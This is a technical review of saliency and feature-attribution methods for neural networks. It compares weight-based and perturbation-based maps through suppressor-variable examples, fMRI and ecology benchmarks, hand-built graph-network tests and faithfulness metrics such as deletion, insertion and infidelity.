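An activation pattern also says less about the model than its name suggests. For ordinary least squares regression, Haufe and colleagues note, replacing the model's output with the true target gives the same covariances, so the weights are not needed at all. Imagine adding a third channel to the example:

x3 = s + e

where e is a small disturbance independent of everything else. The model x1 − x2 already recovers s perfectly, so it gives x3 a weight of zero. But x3 contains the signal, and its activation pattern value is 1, the same as that of x1. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, give a medical version. A classifier may need only a few regions of the brain to recognise Alzheimer's disease, although the disease affects other regions too.

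### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores of many methods for a more general version of the two-channel example. The first input is the label, 1 or −1, plus noise. The second is noise alone, and the two noises have a correlation of c. If their standard deviations are σ1 and σ2, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

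w2 / w1 = −c · σ1 / σ2

The suppressor therefore gets a nonzero weight whenever the noises are correlated. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 for the informative input and −0.71 for the suppressor. By the paper's formulas, removing the suppressor raises the mean squared error by 0.25, and removing the informative input raises it by 1.02. Shuffling them raises it by 0.51 and 1.91, respectively. Shuffling the suppressor raises the error exactly twice as much as removing it, because shuffling adds new noise as well as ending the cancellation.

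Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP also give the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that give it exactly zero all use the data as well as the model. They include activation patterns, M-plots, FIRM and PatternAttribution. M-plots and FIRM are based on the model's average output across cases with the same value of one input. PatternAttribution is a version of relevance propagation that multiplies each weight by its activation pattern.

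Wilming and colleagues warn that keeping only the top-ranked inputs usually doesn't solve the problem. They give an example where the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative input, so ranking by weight puts the suppressor first. Under their formulas for shuffling, however, the informative input scores higher by twice its own weight, regardless of the noise, so shuffling always ranks the inputs correctly in this two-input model.

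Wilming and colleagues define an important input as one that has a statistical association with the target, so they count any score for a suppressor as an error. But this definition also excludes some inputs that predict the target only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when two inputs have the same sign and −1 when they don't, and all combinations of signs are equally common. Neither input is associated with the target by itself, so neither counts as important, although together they determine it completely. Wilming and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

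*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) applies the argument to discrimination. It argues that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" the attribute for prediction, since the model may only be removing its influence from other inputs. But removing that influence is also a use. In the blood test example, changing the patient's recorded sex changes the diagnosis. An auditor would want to know that, even though a high score for sex doesn't show that sex predicts the disease.

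### True to the model or true to the data

The three-channel example shows why no single map can describe both the model and the data. The model uses x2, which has no association with the signal, and ignores x3, which has a strong one. A map that describes the model must therefore give x2 a score and x3 none, while a map that shows which inputs are associated with the signal must do the opposite.

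The table gives the scores for a case with s = 1, d = 3 and e = 0, so the inputs are 4, 3 and 1. The disturbances d and e are normally distributed with standard deviations of 3 and 1.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Removal, baseline zero | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley values, replacements drawn independently | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley values, replacements matched to the kept inputs | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
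| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight times activation pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows of Shapley values use the same model and formula and differ only in where the replacements come from. Independent replacements are drawn without regard to the remaining inputs, as in ordinary shuffling, while matched replacements come only from cases with the same remaining inputs, much like Zintgraf and colleagues' conditional samples.

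Matched replacement gives x3 a score because x3 helps to predict the model's output. If only x3 = 1 is known, s is probably 1, so the output averages 0.76 over the matching cases. The model never uses x3, yet x3 gets the highest score of the three. The suppressor, x2, gets a score because it adds information once x1 is known. Knowing only x2 leaves the average output at 0. Knowing only x1 = 4 gives an average of 0.42, because the disturbance might be 3 or 5. Adding x2 identifies the disturbance and raises the output to 1. Even the data-based version of SHAP therefore fails Wilming and colleagues' definition.

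Lundberg and Lee proposed matched replacement for SHAP but, according to their paper, approximated it with independent replacement to save computation. Aas and colleagues later developed a way to estimate the matched version. Janzing and colleagues (2020) argued instead that independent replacement is the right choice in principle and that the matched version is flawed.

Janzing and colleagues have the better case for explaining a network, since a nonzero score for an input that the network ignores is false as a statement about the network. But independent replacement can create the unrealistic inputs that make perturbation-based maps unreliable. These inputs do no harm in a linear model, where the weights are the same everywhere, but a deep network may respond to them unpredictably. Drawing realistic replacements reduces that risk but changes the question from what the network does with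 an input to what the input reveals about the network's output. The restricted shuffling of correlated variables involves the same choice.

PatternAttribution gives a score only to x1, the one input that the model uses and that contains the signal. This helps to find inputs that meet both conditions, but it hides the model's dependence on x2. If a faulty sensor changed x2, the predictions would fail even though the map gave x2 no score.

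### Decoding mental states from brain scans

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, measured both kinds of truth on the same networks. They used three sets of functional MRI scans, which record changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity:

- 44 people moving their left or right fingers, their left or right toes, or their tongue
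- 44 people looking at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools during a memory task
- 58 people feeling heat on the forearm or thinking about a former partner who had rejected them

For each dataset, they trained ten convolutional networks to recognise the mental state from a scan. The networks' average accuracy on people outside the training data was 96.2% for movements, 77.8% for pictures, and 89.3% for heat and rejection.

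To see whether the maps matched known brain activity, the researchers compared them with two references. One was a general linear model, the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately for a link between its activity and a mental state. The other was NeuroQuery, a program that uses the findings of 13,459 publications to predict where activity should occur. The researchers measured the match with mutual information, which is high when one map helps predict the other, even if the relationship isn't linear.

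To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-ranked voxels to zero, increasing the proportion in steps up to 50%, and recorded the proportion at which the network's accuracy first fell to chance. They considered a map more faithful if this proportion was smaller.

| Method | Other inputs the network runs on | Better match with known activity | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | yes | no |
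| Guided backpropagation | none | yes | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | none | yes | no |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies | yes | no |
| Gradient times input | none | no | yes |
| Relevance propagation | none | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT | a baseline | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | points between a baseline and the scan | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 50 scans from the dataset as baselines | no | yes |

Thomas and colleagues call the first four methods "sensitivity analyses", meaning gradient methods. All nine methods calculate their scores with a backward pass through the weights. Five are weight-based in the strict sense, and the other four also run the network on additional inputs, but none makes its map by removing voxels. The benchmark uses perturbation only to test faithfulness, so the results don't show whether weight-based or perturbation-based maps are better.

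The researchers attribute the split to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, so a network can recognise a mental state from a few of them and ignore the rest, as the model above ignores x3. A faithful map then marks only those few, while the standard analysis marks the whole active region. Suppressors could widen the gap, because a faithful map would include a voxel that the network uses only to cancel noise, but an analysis of one voxel at a time would not mark it.

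Redundancy explains why a faithful map can miss active voxels, but not why gradient maps would include them, since the gradient is also zero for a voxel that the network ignores. Thomas and colleagues suggest that gradient maps capture every voxel the decision is sensitive to, even those that contribute little to it. For example, if a voxel's activity is close to zero in one scan, its gradient can be large, but its gradient times input is close to zero.

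The test probably accounts for part of the split. All five of the more faithful methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so they estimate contributions. Setting inputs to zero favoured such maps in Han and colleagues' experiment too. Thomas and colleagues also used the absolute value of the gradient for two of the four other methods. Those maps can't distinguish evidence for a mental state from evidence against it, and removing evidence against the correct state makes the network more accurate. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the two groups of maps differ, but weaker evidence that gradients misrepresent the network.

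Thomas and colleagues found that guided backpropagation matched known activity best and that its maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. They randomised every layer, so this result is consistent with the method's failures when only the later layers changed.

They recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for understanding a network's decisions, or DeepLIFT or integrated gradients where DeepLIFT SHAP isn't practical. They recommend guided backpropagation or the plain gradient for studying the brain. This second recommendation is harder to justify, because a method chosen for its agreement with the standard analysis is unlikely to reveal much that the standard analysis misses. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such comparisons assume the reference map contains all the relevant information.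 They instead compare each map with the difference between the activity typical of one class and the average over all classes. That reference also describes the data, so a poor match could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network uses only some of the available information.

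## Which kind of map is more accurate when the right answer is known?

To measure a map's accuracy, researchers need to know which inputs matter. One way is to generate data from a known formula, train a network on the data and compare the map with the formula. Another is to set the network's weights by hand, so that researchers already know how it works. With the first method, the formula describes the data but may not describe the network, because a network can predict well without learning the formula.

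### Contests between methods in ecology

The first well-known comparison was made without a known right answer. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven methods on networks that predicted the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat features. Two of the methods, partial derivatives (gradients) and Garson's algorithm, were weight-based. The other five, including Perturb, which adds noise, and Profile, changed or removed inputs.

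de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, describe how Profile works. It moves one input from its minimum to its maximum in ten equal steps. The other inputs stay fixed, first all at their minimum, then at their lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. At each step, the method takes the median of the five outputs, and the input's score is the height of the resulting curve. In the small network, if all three inputs run from −1 to 1, the curve for x3 is a V with a height of 1. Profile therefore detects an input that gets a connection weight of 0.

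The last three methods were "stepwise" and recorded how the error changed when an input was added or removed. One deleted the input's weights from the trained network, and another fixed the input at its mean. Gevrey and colleagues got exactly the same results from these two. Deleting an input's weights has the same effect as setting the input to zero, so the results must be identical if each input has a mean of zero.

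Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives because they gave the most complete results, and placed the Profile method second. Perturb and Garson's algorithm ranked the inputs well but were unstable, and the classical stepwise method came last. Because nobody knew which features of a stream really determine where trout nest, the study could compare the methods' detail and stability but not their accuracy.

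In *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, Montaño and Palmer (2003) reported that their new method described the effects of inputs better than the sizes of the weights or earlier kinds of sensitivity analysis did. Their method summarises each input's effect as a slope, and they designed it for both categories and continuous measurements.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* that a real dataset can't show which method is right. They generated data from numerical relationships they had chosen, so they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. They then tested the methods from the trout study and connection weights, which Olden had helped to develop. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods.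 Only connection weights consistently ranked every input correctly. The others found the first few important inputs or none, and Garson's algorithm, the most popular method in ecology at the time, did worst.

A perturbation method soon matched this result. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) randomised one input at a time and measured how much predictive ability the network lost. They simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (collinear inputs are strongly correlated with each other). Their method ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and did as well as connection weights or better. It also works for any architecture, because it needs only the network's outputs.

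Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws. Fischer ran a new simulation and found Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in every sample, reversing part of Olden and colleagues' result.

In all of these studies except Fischer's, at least one author had helped to develop a method that came out best or joint best. The results could still be right, but whoever designs a simulation chooses the relationships in it, and this choice can determine which method does best.

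### How the simulated relationship can decide the winner

Suppose the data follow y = 2 · x1 + x2, a third input x3 has no effect, and all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The following network reproduces the formula exactly:

- h1 = ReLU(10 + x1 + x2 + 3 · x3)
- h2 = ReLU(10 − x1 + 3 · x3)
- y = h1 − h2

The biases of 10 keep both hidden units active for every input, so the two paths from x3 always cancel. The connection weights are 2, 1 and 0, the same as the coefficients in the formula. Garson's algorithm gives 0.225, 0.1 and 0.675, so it ranks the irrelevant input, x3, first. Training starts from random weights, and the prediction error doesn't penalise a pair of large weights that cancel.

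A U-shaped relationship can have the opposite effect. In the small network, for example, x3 has a connection weight of 0 but ranks first under Garson's algorithm. Comparisons on linear data therefore tend to favour connection weights, while those on data with U-shaped relationships can favour Garson's algorithm. The full title of Fischer's paper refers to a network's "nonlinear regression function", which would fit this explanation, but the difference could also come from how the two studies defined importance.

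### What counts as the true importance

Even a simple formula can have several correct rankings. Take

y = 3 · x1 + x2 + 2 · x3

where every input has a variance of 1, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. The table gives three reasonable definitions of importance.

| Definition | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the formula | 3 | 1 | 2 | x1, x3, x2 |
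| Correlation with y | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.45 | x1, x2, x3 |
| Rise in squared error when a refitted model lacks the input | 1.71 | 0.19 | 4 | x3, x1, x2 |

By correlation, x2 is almost as important as x1, because it rises and falls with x1. It adds little that x1 doesn't already provide, so a model doesn't need it. The third input ranks first by the last definition because no other input can replace it.

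A network that has learned the formula exactly depends on the inputs in the proportions 3, 1 and 2. A map that reports these proportions describes the network correctly, but would score lower in a comparison that defined importance by either of the other two rows. Fischer's title refers to the "unique contributions" of the inputs, and the bottom row is one way to define them. If the studies by Olden and colleagues and by Fischer used different definitions, the same map could be right in one study and wrong in the other.

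The network also may not have learned the formula. When two inputs are strongly correlated, a network can rely on either and predict almost equally well. A map that correctly shows which input the network uses may then not match the formula.

de Oña and Garrido's study shows how much this choice can vary. They used a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. After comparing 30 sizes of hidden layer, they settled on six hidden units and trained 50 networks of that size, which differed only in their random starting weights. They then applied two weight-based methods, connection weights and partial derivatives, and two perturbation-based ones, Perturb and Profile.

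The rankings varied widely from network to network under all four methods. With the weight-based methods, especially partial derivatives, almost any aspect could get any relative importance from 0% to 100%. The perturbation-based scores varied less for some aspects. With Perturb, frequency was always above 55% and cleanliness below 20%, and with Profile, frequency was always above 70% and cleanliness below 50%.

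When de Oña and Garrido averaged the scores over the 50 networks, the four methods gave similar rankings. They recommend this averaging to address instability. It makes sense for someone who wants to know what matters to bus passengers, since the peculiarities of single networks are then just noise. But more stable scores are not necessarily more accurate. If the 50 networks really rely on different inputs, accurate maps will differ between them, and the average may not describe any of them.

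### Patterns planted in brain scans

Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, ran a much larger contest. They compared four ways of finding the voxels that a classifier uses:

- the weights alone
- each weight times its input
- the change in the classifier's output when a voxel is removed
- relevance propagation

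Their classifiers had no hidden layer. Each of the 28,586 voxels connected directly to one output unit per category, and a softmax turned the results into probabilities.

The simulations used real brain scans of people watching film clips, with the voxel positions and category labels scrambled to destroy any real signal. Each of five categories was then given a pattern by adding random values with a slightly positive mean to selected voxels. In the first simulation, each pattern covered 10% of the voxels and shared half of them with each of two other categories, so no voxel belonged to only one category. In the second, the patterns covered between 1% and 20% of the voxels, and two categories had identical patterns. The third contained the second simulation's patterns twice, at two different strengths and assigned to different categories.

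The planted signal was very weak. Its mean was 0.05 in the second simulation, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Standard tests that examined one voxel at a time found no significant differences.

The researchers trained the classifier 1,000 times from different random weights. To set a threshold for the scores, they also trained it 1,000 times on shuffled labels and recorded the scores that arose by chance. With a threshold of 1%, chance alone would mark nearly 290 voxels in a single run. They therefore counted the runs with real labels in which each voxel passed the threshold, and used further shuffled runs to find the highest count that chance could produce.

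The maps recovered the planted patterns, although the plain weights marked too many voxels outside them. The other three methods had similar rates of correct and false detections. Gotsopoulos and colleagues suggest that the weights overfit because they come entirely from the training data, whereas the other methods also use scans of a person who was not in that data.

Some of those false detections may correctly describe the classifier. Suppose a voxel belongs only to the pattern for category B. High activity in that voxel is evidence against category A, so a good classifier gives it a negative weight for A. The answer key for A doesn't include the voxel, since nobody planted a signal for A there, so the plain weight counts as a false detection. Multiplying the weight by the input mostly removes this error, because the voxel's activity is close to zero in the average scan of category A.

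The similarity of the other three methods follows largely from algebra. Without a hidden layer, the logit of category k is

z_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ki · x_i

The researchers had standardised each voxel's activity, so zero stands for its mean. Setting voxel i to zero lowers the logit by the voxel's weight times its input, w_ki · x_i, as in any linear model. The basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same result, because it assigns the voxel the fraction w_ki · x_i / z_k of the total, z_k. Starting from the probability instead of the logit multiplies all the voxels' scores for that scan by the same number.

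Gotsopoulos and colleagues measured removal by the change in probability, which makes a small difference. A single voxel among thousands barely changes the output, so the fall in the probability p_k is very nearly

p_k · (w_ki − Σ_j p_j · w_ji) · x_i

This is again a weight times the input, but the weight is measured relative to the voxel's average weight over all categories. The contest therefore compared weights with weights times inputs, which correspond to the rates and contributions in the investment example. It couldn't show whether weight-based or perturbation-based maps are more accurate in a deep network, where removal and relevance propagation can give very different results.

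By the same algebra, relevance propagation's scores for one scan in a classifier without a hidden layer are the weights times the inputs, multiplied by a common factor, so they contain no additional information about combinations of voxels. This weakens Gotsopoulos and colleagues' argument that the first three methods have a problem because they score each voxel separately, and that relevance propagation solves it by distributing the actual output.

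The researchers also retrained the classifier on the third simulation with a strong penalty on large weights. Its accuracy fell almost to chance, but the maps still marked the planted regions. This shows that the right answer used to score the maps described the data, not the classifier. The result is encouraging for a neuroscientist looking for a weak signal, but a map that matches the planted regions this well may describe a classifier that hardly works.

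Gotsopoulos and colleagues also applied the four methods to two real datasets. In one, 21 people watched film clips chosen to evoke disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. The maps marked visual areas as well as deeper regions known to be involved in emotion, such as the amygdala. The researchers concluded that the classifier was partly recognising what the clips looked like. In the other dataset, six people looked at pictures in eight categories, including faces, houses and shoes, and the maps marked mainly visual areas.

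For sadness, all four methods marked some voxels in more than half of the runs, even though those voxels were about equally active for sadness and the other categories. The researchers take this as a sign of complex interactions between voxels. Suppressors, which only cancel noise in other voxels, would produce the same result, and the real scans can't distinguish the two explanations because the right answer isn't known for them.

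### Networks with weights set by hand

Checking a sensitivity map against what a network actually computes requires a network whose workings are known. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks for chemistry in *WOMBAT*, choosing every weight by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one motif, a particular group of connected atoms. They are graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms linked by bonds. In each layer, every atom combines messages from its neighbours.

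Each network was tested on millions of real molecules and made no errors. More than five million of these molecules lacked the motif, though many contained parts of it. If a map of one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the mistake can't come from a shortcut that the network learned in training.

The answer key consists of the atoms in every copy of the motif. In this design, setting an atom's features to zero also mimics removing the atom unusually well. Each message is a product of three numbers, which depend on the sender, the receiver and the bond, so zeroing the features stops all messages to and from the atom.

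Matuszek and colleagues tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values estimated from random samples, and three methods designed for graphs. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the molecule that preserves the prediction, SubgraphX searches for a group of atoms that matter together, and PGExplainer trains a second network to predict which bonds are important.

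They also gave each network two alternative final steps. One outputs the strength of the best match anywhere in the molecule, and the other outputs 1 if there is a match and 0 if there isn't. The table shows the average accuracy over the 14 networks for molecules that contain the motif. Accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

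| Method | Strength of best match | Exactly 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The gradient and gradient times input do no better than chance in the right-hand column because the output is saturated at 1, which gives every atom a score of zero. With the other final step, the output depends only on the strongest match, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient marks one copy and misses the other.

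The paper concludes that gradient-based methods and Shapley values clearly outperform the "perturbation-based" GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The table doesn't support a general ranking of the two families, because Shapley values and SubgraphX also depend on running the network on altered molecules. Integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, one from each family, did best. Unlike the plain gradient, both account for large changes to the input.

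The researchers didn't test removing atoms one at a time, but the results for a 1-or-0 output follow from the rule each network uses. If the molecule contains one copy of the motif, removing any atom in the motif lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other atom changes nothing, so the map is perfect. If the molecule contains two separate copies, removing any single atom leaves at least one copy intact, so the output stays at 1 and every atom scores zero.

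Exact Shapley values would handle both cases. With a single copy of the motif, all its atoms would share the credit equally and the others would get none. The sampled version makes errors because it adds pieces of the molecule in a limited number of random orders. In each order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last missing piece of a motif is added, and only that piece gets credit. The 100 orders used in the benchmark can miss some pieces of a large motif or credit them unevenly. For one of the largest motifs, the ranking was perfect in only 3 of 22 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues confirmed that larger samples gave better maps. They could test this slow method on only about 100 molecules with each motif, compared with up to 10,000 for integrated gradients.

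PGExplainer has a different limitation. It scores each bond using the last-layer activity of the two atoms the bond joins. In these networks, most atoms, including many in the motif, have no activity in that layer, so PGExplainer receives the same input for relevant and irrelevant bonds. GNNExplainer's failure is harder to explain. The researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule with a simple motif, and none produced the right answer.

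### How integrated gradients credit the wrong atom

For 11 of the 14 motifs, integrated gradients with the 1-or-0 output ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested. It did worst on a motif containing a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups, with mistakes in 173 of 1,137 molecules. In one of these, the nitrogen was also bonded to a methyl group outside the motif, whose carbon atom scored higher than some atoms in the motif.

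Matuszek and colleagues traced the error through the weights. To avoid counting mistakes, the network has separate detectors for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and a nitrogen with four. Integrated gradients multiplies all the features of the molecule by a number α that rises from 0 to 1. Since each message is a product of three features, the message from each carbon to the nitrogen has a strength of α³. With four carbons, the first unit in the four-carbon detector calculates

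ReLU(4 · α³ − 3)

This unit stays at zero until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, strengthening any of the four carbons, including the one in the methyl group, increases the unit's output. The next layers have their own thresholds, so the effect reaches the final output only when α is about 0.96. There the gradient of the methyl carbon rises sharply, then disappears once the output is saturated. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path, so this short spike gives the methyl carbon a positive score.

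Removing the methyl group from the complete molecule doesn't change the output, because the nitrogen then has three carbon neighbours and the other detector recognises the motif. If the methyl carbon is only partly present, however, the output can fall to 0, because the carbon's signal is strong enough to block the three-carbon detector but too weak to activate the four-carbon one. This error in integrated gradients comes entirely from the inputs on its path, which are artificial because no real molecule contains a fraction of an atom. The method is nevertheless often grouped with those that avoid artificial inputs.

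Whether the score is an error depends on what the answer key should describe. The key in *WOMBAT* lists the atoms that the output depends on, and the methyl carbon isn't one of them. But the methyl carbon's signal does pass through the four-carbon detector when the network processes this molecule. A key that lists the atoms involved in the calculation could reasonably include it, so even complete knowledge of a network doesn't produce a single answer key.

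### The same task with different weights

Matuszek and colleagues also built several networks for one of the simplest motifs, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. In the original version, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the motif. Another version added four layers that only pass the signals on, with each signal multiplied by one from a neighbouring atom. This network detected the motif just as reliably in a validation on a million molecules, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules tested. The average accuracy of the ranking was still 0.97, so most of the mistakes were small.

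This is consistent with the earlier result that integrated gradients can't distinguish two networks with the same function. The two versions give the same outputs for real molecules, where every feature is 0 or 1, but different outputs for the fractional inputs between the baseline and the molecule, so they are different functions.

PGExplainer's accuracy also depended on the weights. In the original network, it had learned to detect a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, but not the carbon's other single bond. Nearly every such carbon has that bond, so the shortcut worked except in a rare group of charged molecules. PGExplainer was always right in a version whose last layer marked only the carbon at the centre of the motif. When the last layer marked that carbon's neighbours instead, PGExplainer's ranking was perfect in only 5% of molecules.

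A final network with a more conventional design detected molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). The ranking of the methods changed completely for this network.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.788 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 |
| Gradient times input | 0.708 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.708 |
| SubgraphX | 0.656 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.649 |
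| PGExplainer | 0.500 |

The plain gradient was the only method that ranked the atoms perfectly in any molecule, and it did so in only 3 of 9,999. Its lead was partly luck, because this network represents oxygen as a row of zeros. Replacing an oxygen atom's features with a baseline of zero therefore changes nothing, so integrated gradients and Shapley values assigned the oxygen no importance, although the network's prediction depends on it. The plain gradient marked the oxygen only because it also measures the effect of changing the atom to a different element.

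Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another. Hand-built networks show that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks. The researchers also mention B-XAIC, a recent benchmark for trained networks that has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks. Its answer key again assumes that the networks have learned the intended rule, so a wrong map could be the fault of either the method or the network.

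The network for fluorine and carbonyl groups also shows that the result depends on how removal is defined. All the methods that set features to zero left the atoms and bonds in place. For example, the atom next to the fluorine adds nothing to the score through its own features, but the network detects the fluorine only through the bond between them. Cutting that bond would have lowered the output and shown that the output depends on both atoms.

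## How can a map be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody knows which inputs most trained networks use, so researchers cannot compare a map with the right answer. They can still compare it with the network's behaviour. Changing the inputs that a map ranks highest should affect the output more than changing the ones it ranks lowest, and most standard tests check whether this happens.

### Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping

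A deletion test follows the map's ranking from the top:

1. Run the network on the intact input and note the class score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input or patch with a baseline value and run the network again.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the score against the fraction replaced and calculate the area under the curve.

If the top-ranked inputs matter most, the score falls early and the area is small. An insertion test starts with only baseline values and restores the original values in the same order, so a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in the paper that introduced random masks.

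The same ranking can do well on one test and badly on the other. The table shows the small network's outputs at (1, 1, 0.5) as inputs are set to zero or restored from zero, and uses the average output instead of the area.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.875 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.875 |
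| x1, x3, x2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 |

The ranking in the bottom row has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Restoring x1 first raises the output by 1, but deleting it first changes nothing because x2 is still there. Neither test distinguishes the ranking that puts x3 first from the one that puts it last.

Pixel flipping is an earlier version of the deletion test. Bach and colleagues had flipped black and white pixels, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the highest-ranked squares, one after another, with random values. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, because only the order of the most relevant regions interested them. The result is the "area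 over the perturbation curve":

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [ f(x) − f(x after k squares) ]

where f is the class score, k runs from 0 to L, and the researchers average the result over all pictures. A larger value is better.

Samek and colleagues compared relevance propagation, DeconvNet and the gradient on three sets of 5,040 photographs. Relevance propagation did best on all three, and DeconvNet came second. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random ranking. The same network's gradient maps beat random rankings, at least in the early steps, on pictures from MIT Places, which the network was trained on. The researchers suggest that training had not properly shaped the network's local slopes around pictures from other collections.

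Ignoring signs may have put the gradient maps at a disadvantage, as in the brain-scan benchmark. But the DeconvNet maps also ignored signs and still beat random rankings, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Samek and his four co-authors had all helped to develop relevance propagation. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because pixel flipping doesn't assume that relevance is conserved from layer to layer. But replacing a square with random values is a large change, which suits maps of contributions better than maps of rates. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem.

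A secondary check compared the file sizes of the compressed maps, on the grounds that a good map marks only the relevant regions. Relevance propagation produced the smallest files. File size measures only how tidy a map is, since an empty map would compress best.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that also uses their sizes:

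infidelity = E[ ( Σ_i I_i · Φ_i − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I_i is the amount subtracted from input i, and Φ_i is that input's score, expressed as the change in output per unit of input. If the scores were exact, the output would fall by the sum of I_i · Φ_i. The test squares the difference between this sum and the actual fall, then averages it over many random perturbations, so a perfect result is zero.

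The researcher's choice of perturbation can determine which map scores best. At (1, 1, 0.5), the gradient of the small network is (0, 0, 1). Dividing the occlusion scores by the inputs gives the same rates. Dividing either the Shapley values or the integrated gradients scores by the inputs gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). The table compares the falls in output that these rates imply with the actual falls.

| Change | Actual fall | Gradient or occlusion | Integrated gradients or Shapley values |
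|---|---|---|---|
| x1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3 set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three set to 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x3 set to −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the test removes one randomly chosen input at a time, the gradient and occlusion have an infidelity of 0 and the other two methods have an infidelity of 0.17. If it removes all three inputs together, the gradient and occlusion have an infidelity of 1 and the other two have 0. All four methods fail when x3 changes to −0.5, although a map that gave x3 a score of zero would pass.

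Yeh and colleagues prove the general version. The map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient for vanishingly small changes to single inputs, occlusion for removing single inputs, and Shapley values for removing random sets of inputs, weighted as in Kernel SHAP. If the only perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, every map that satisfies completeness has zero infidelity, however it divides the total among the inputs.

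### Do the tests favour perturbation-based maps?

The central objection to all these tests is that they are circular. They define a faithful map as one that predicts the effects of perturbing the input, which gives an advantage to maps made from perturbations.

The algebra of infidelity supports the objection. Infidelity is an average squared error, so the map that minimises it is an ordinary least-squares fit of the changes in output to the changes in input. Anyone can compute this map by running the network on enough perturbed inputs, and no weight-based map can have lower infidelity for the same perturbations.

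One perturbation in Yeh and colleagues' experiments removed square patches from pictures. On handwritten digits, the map fitted to this perturbation had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for Kernel SHAP, 1.88 for integrated gradients and 2.38 for gradient times input. When they used Kernel SHAP's own perturbation instead, Kernel SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They expected both results, because each method minimises infidelity under its own perturbation.

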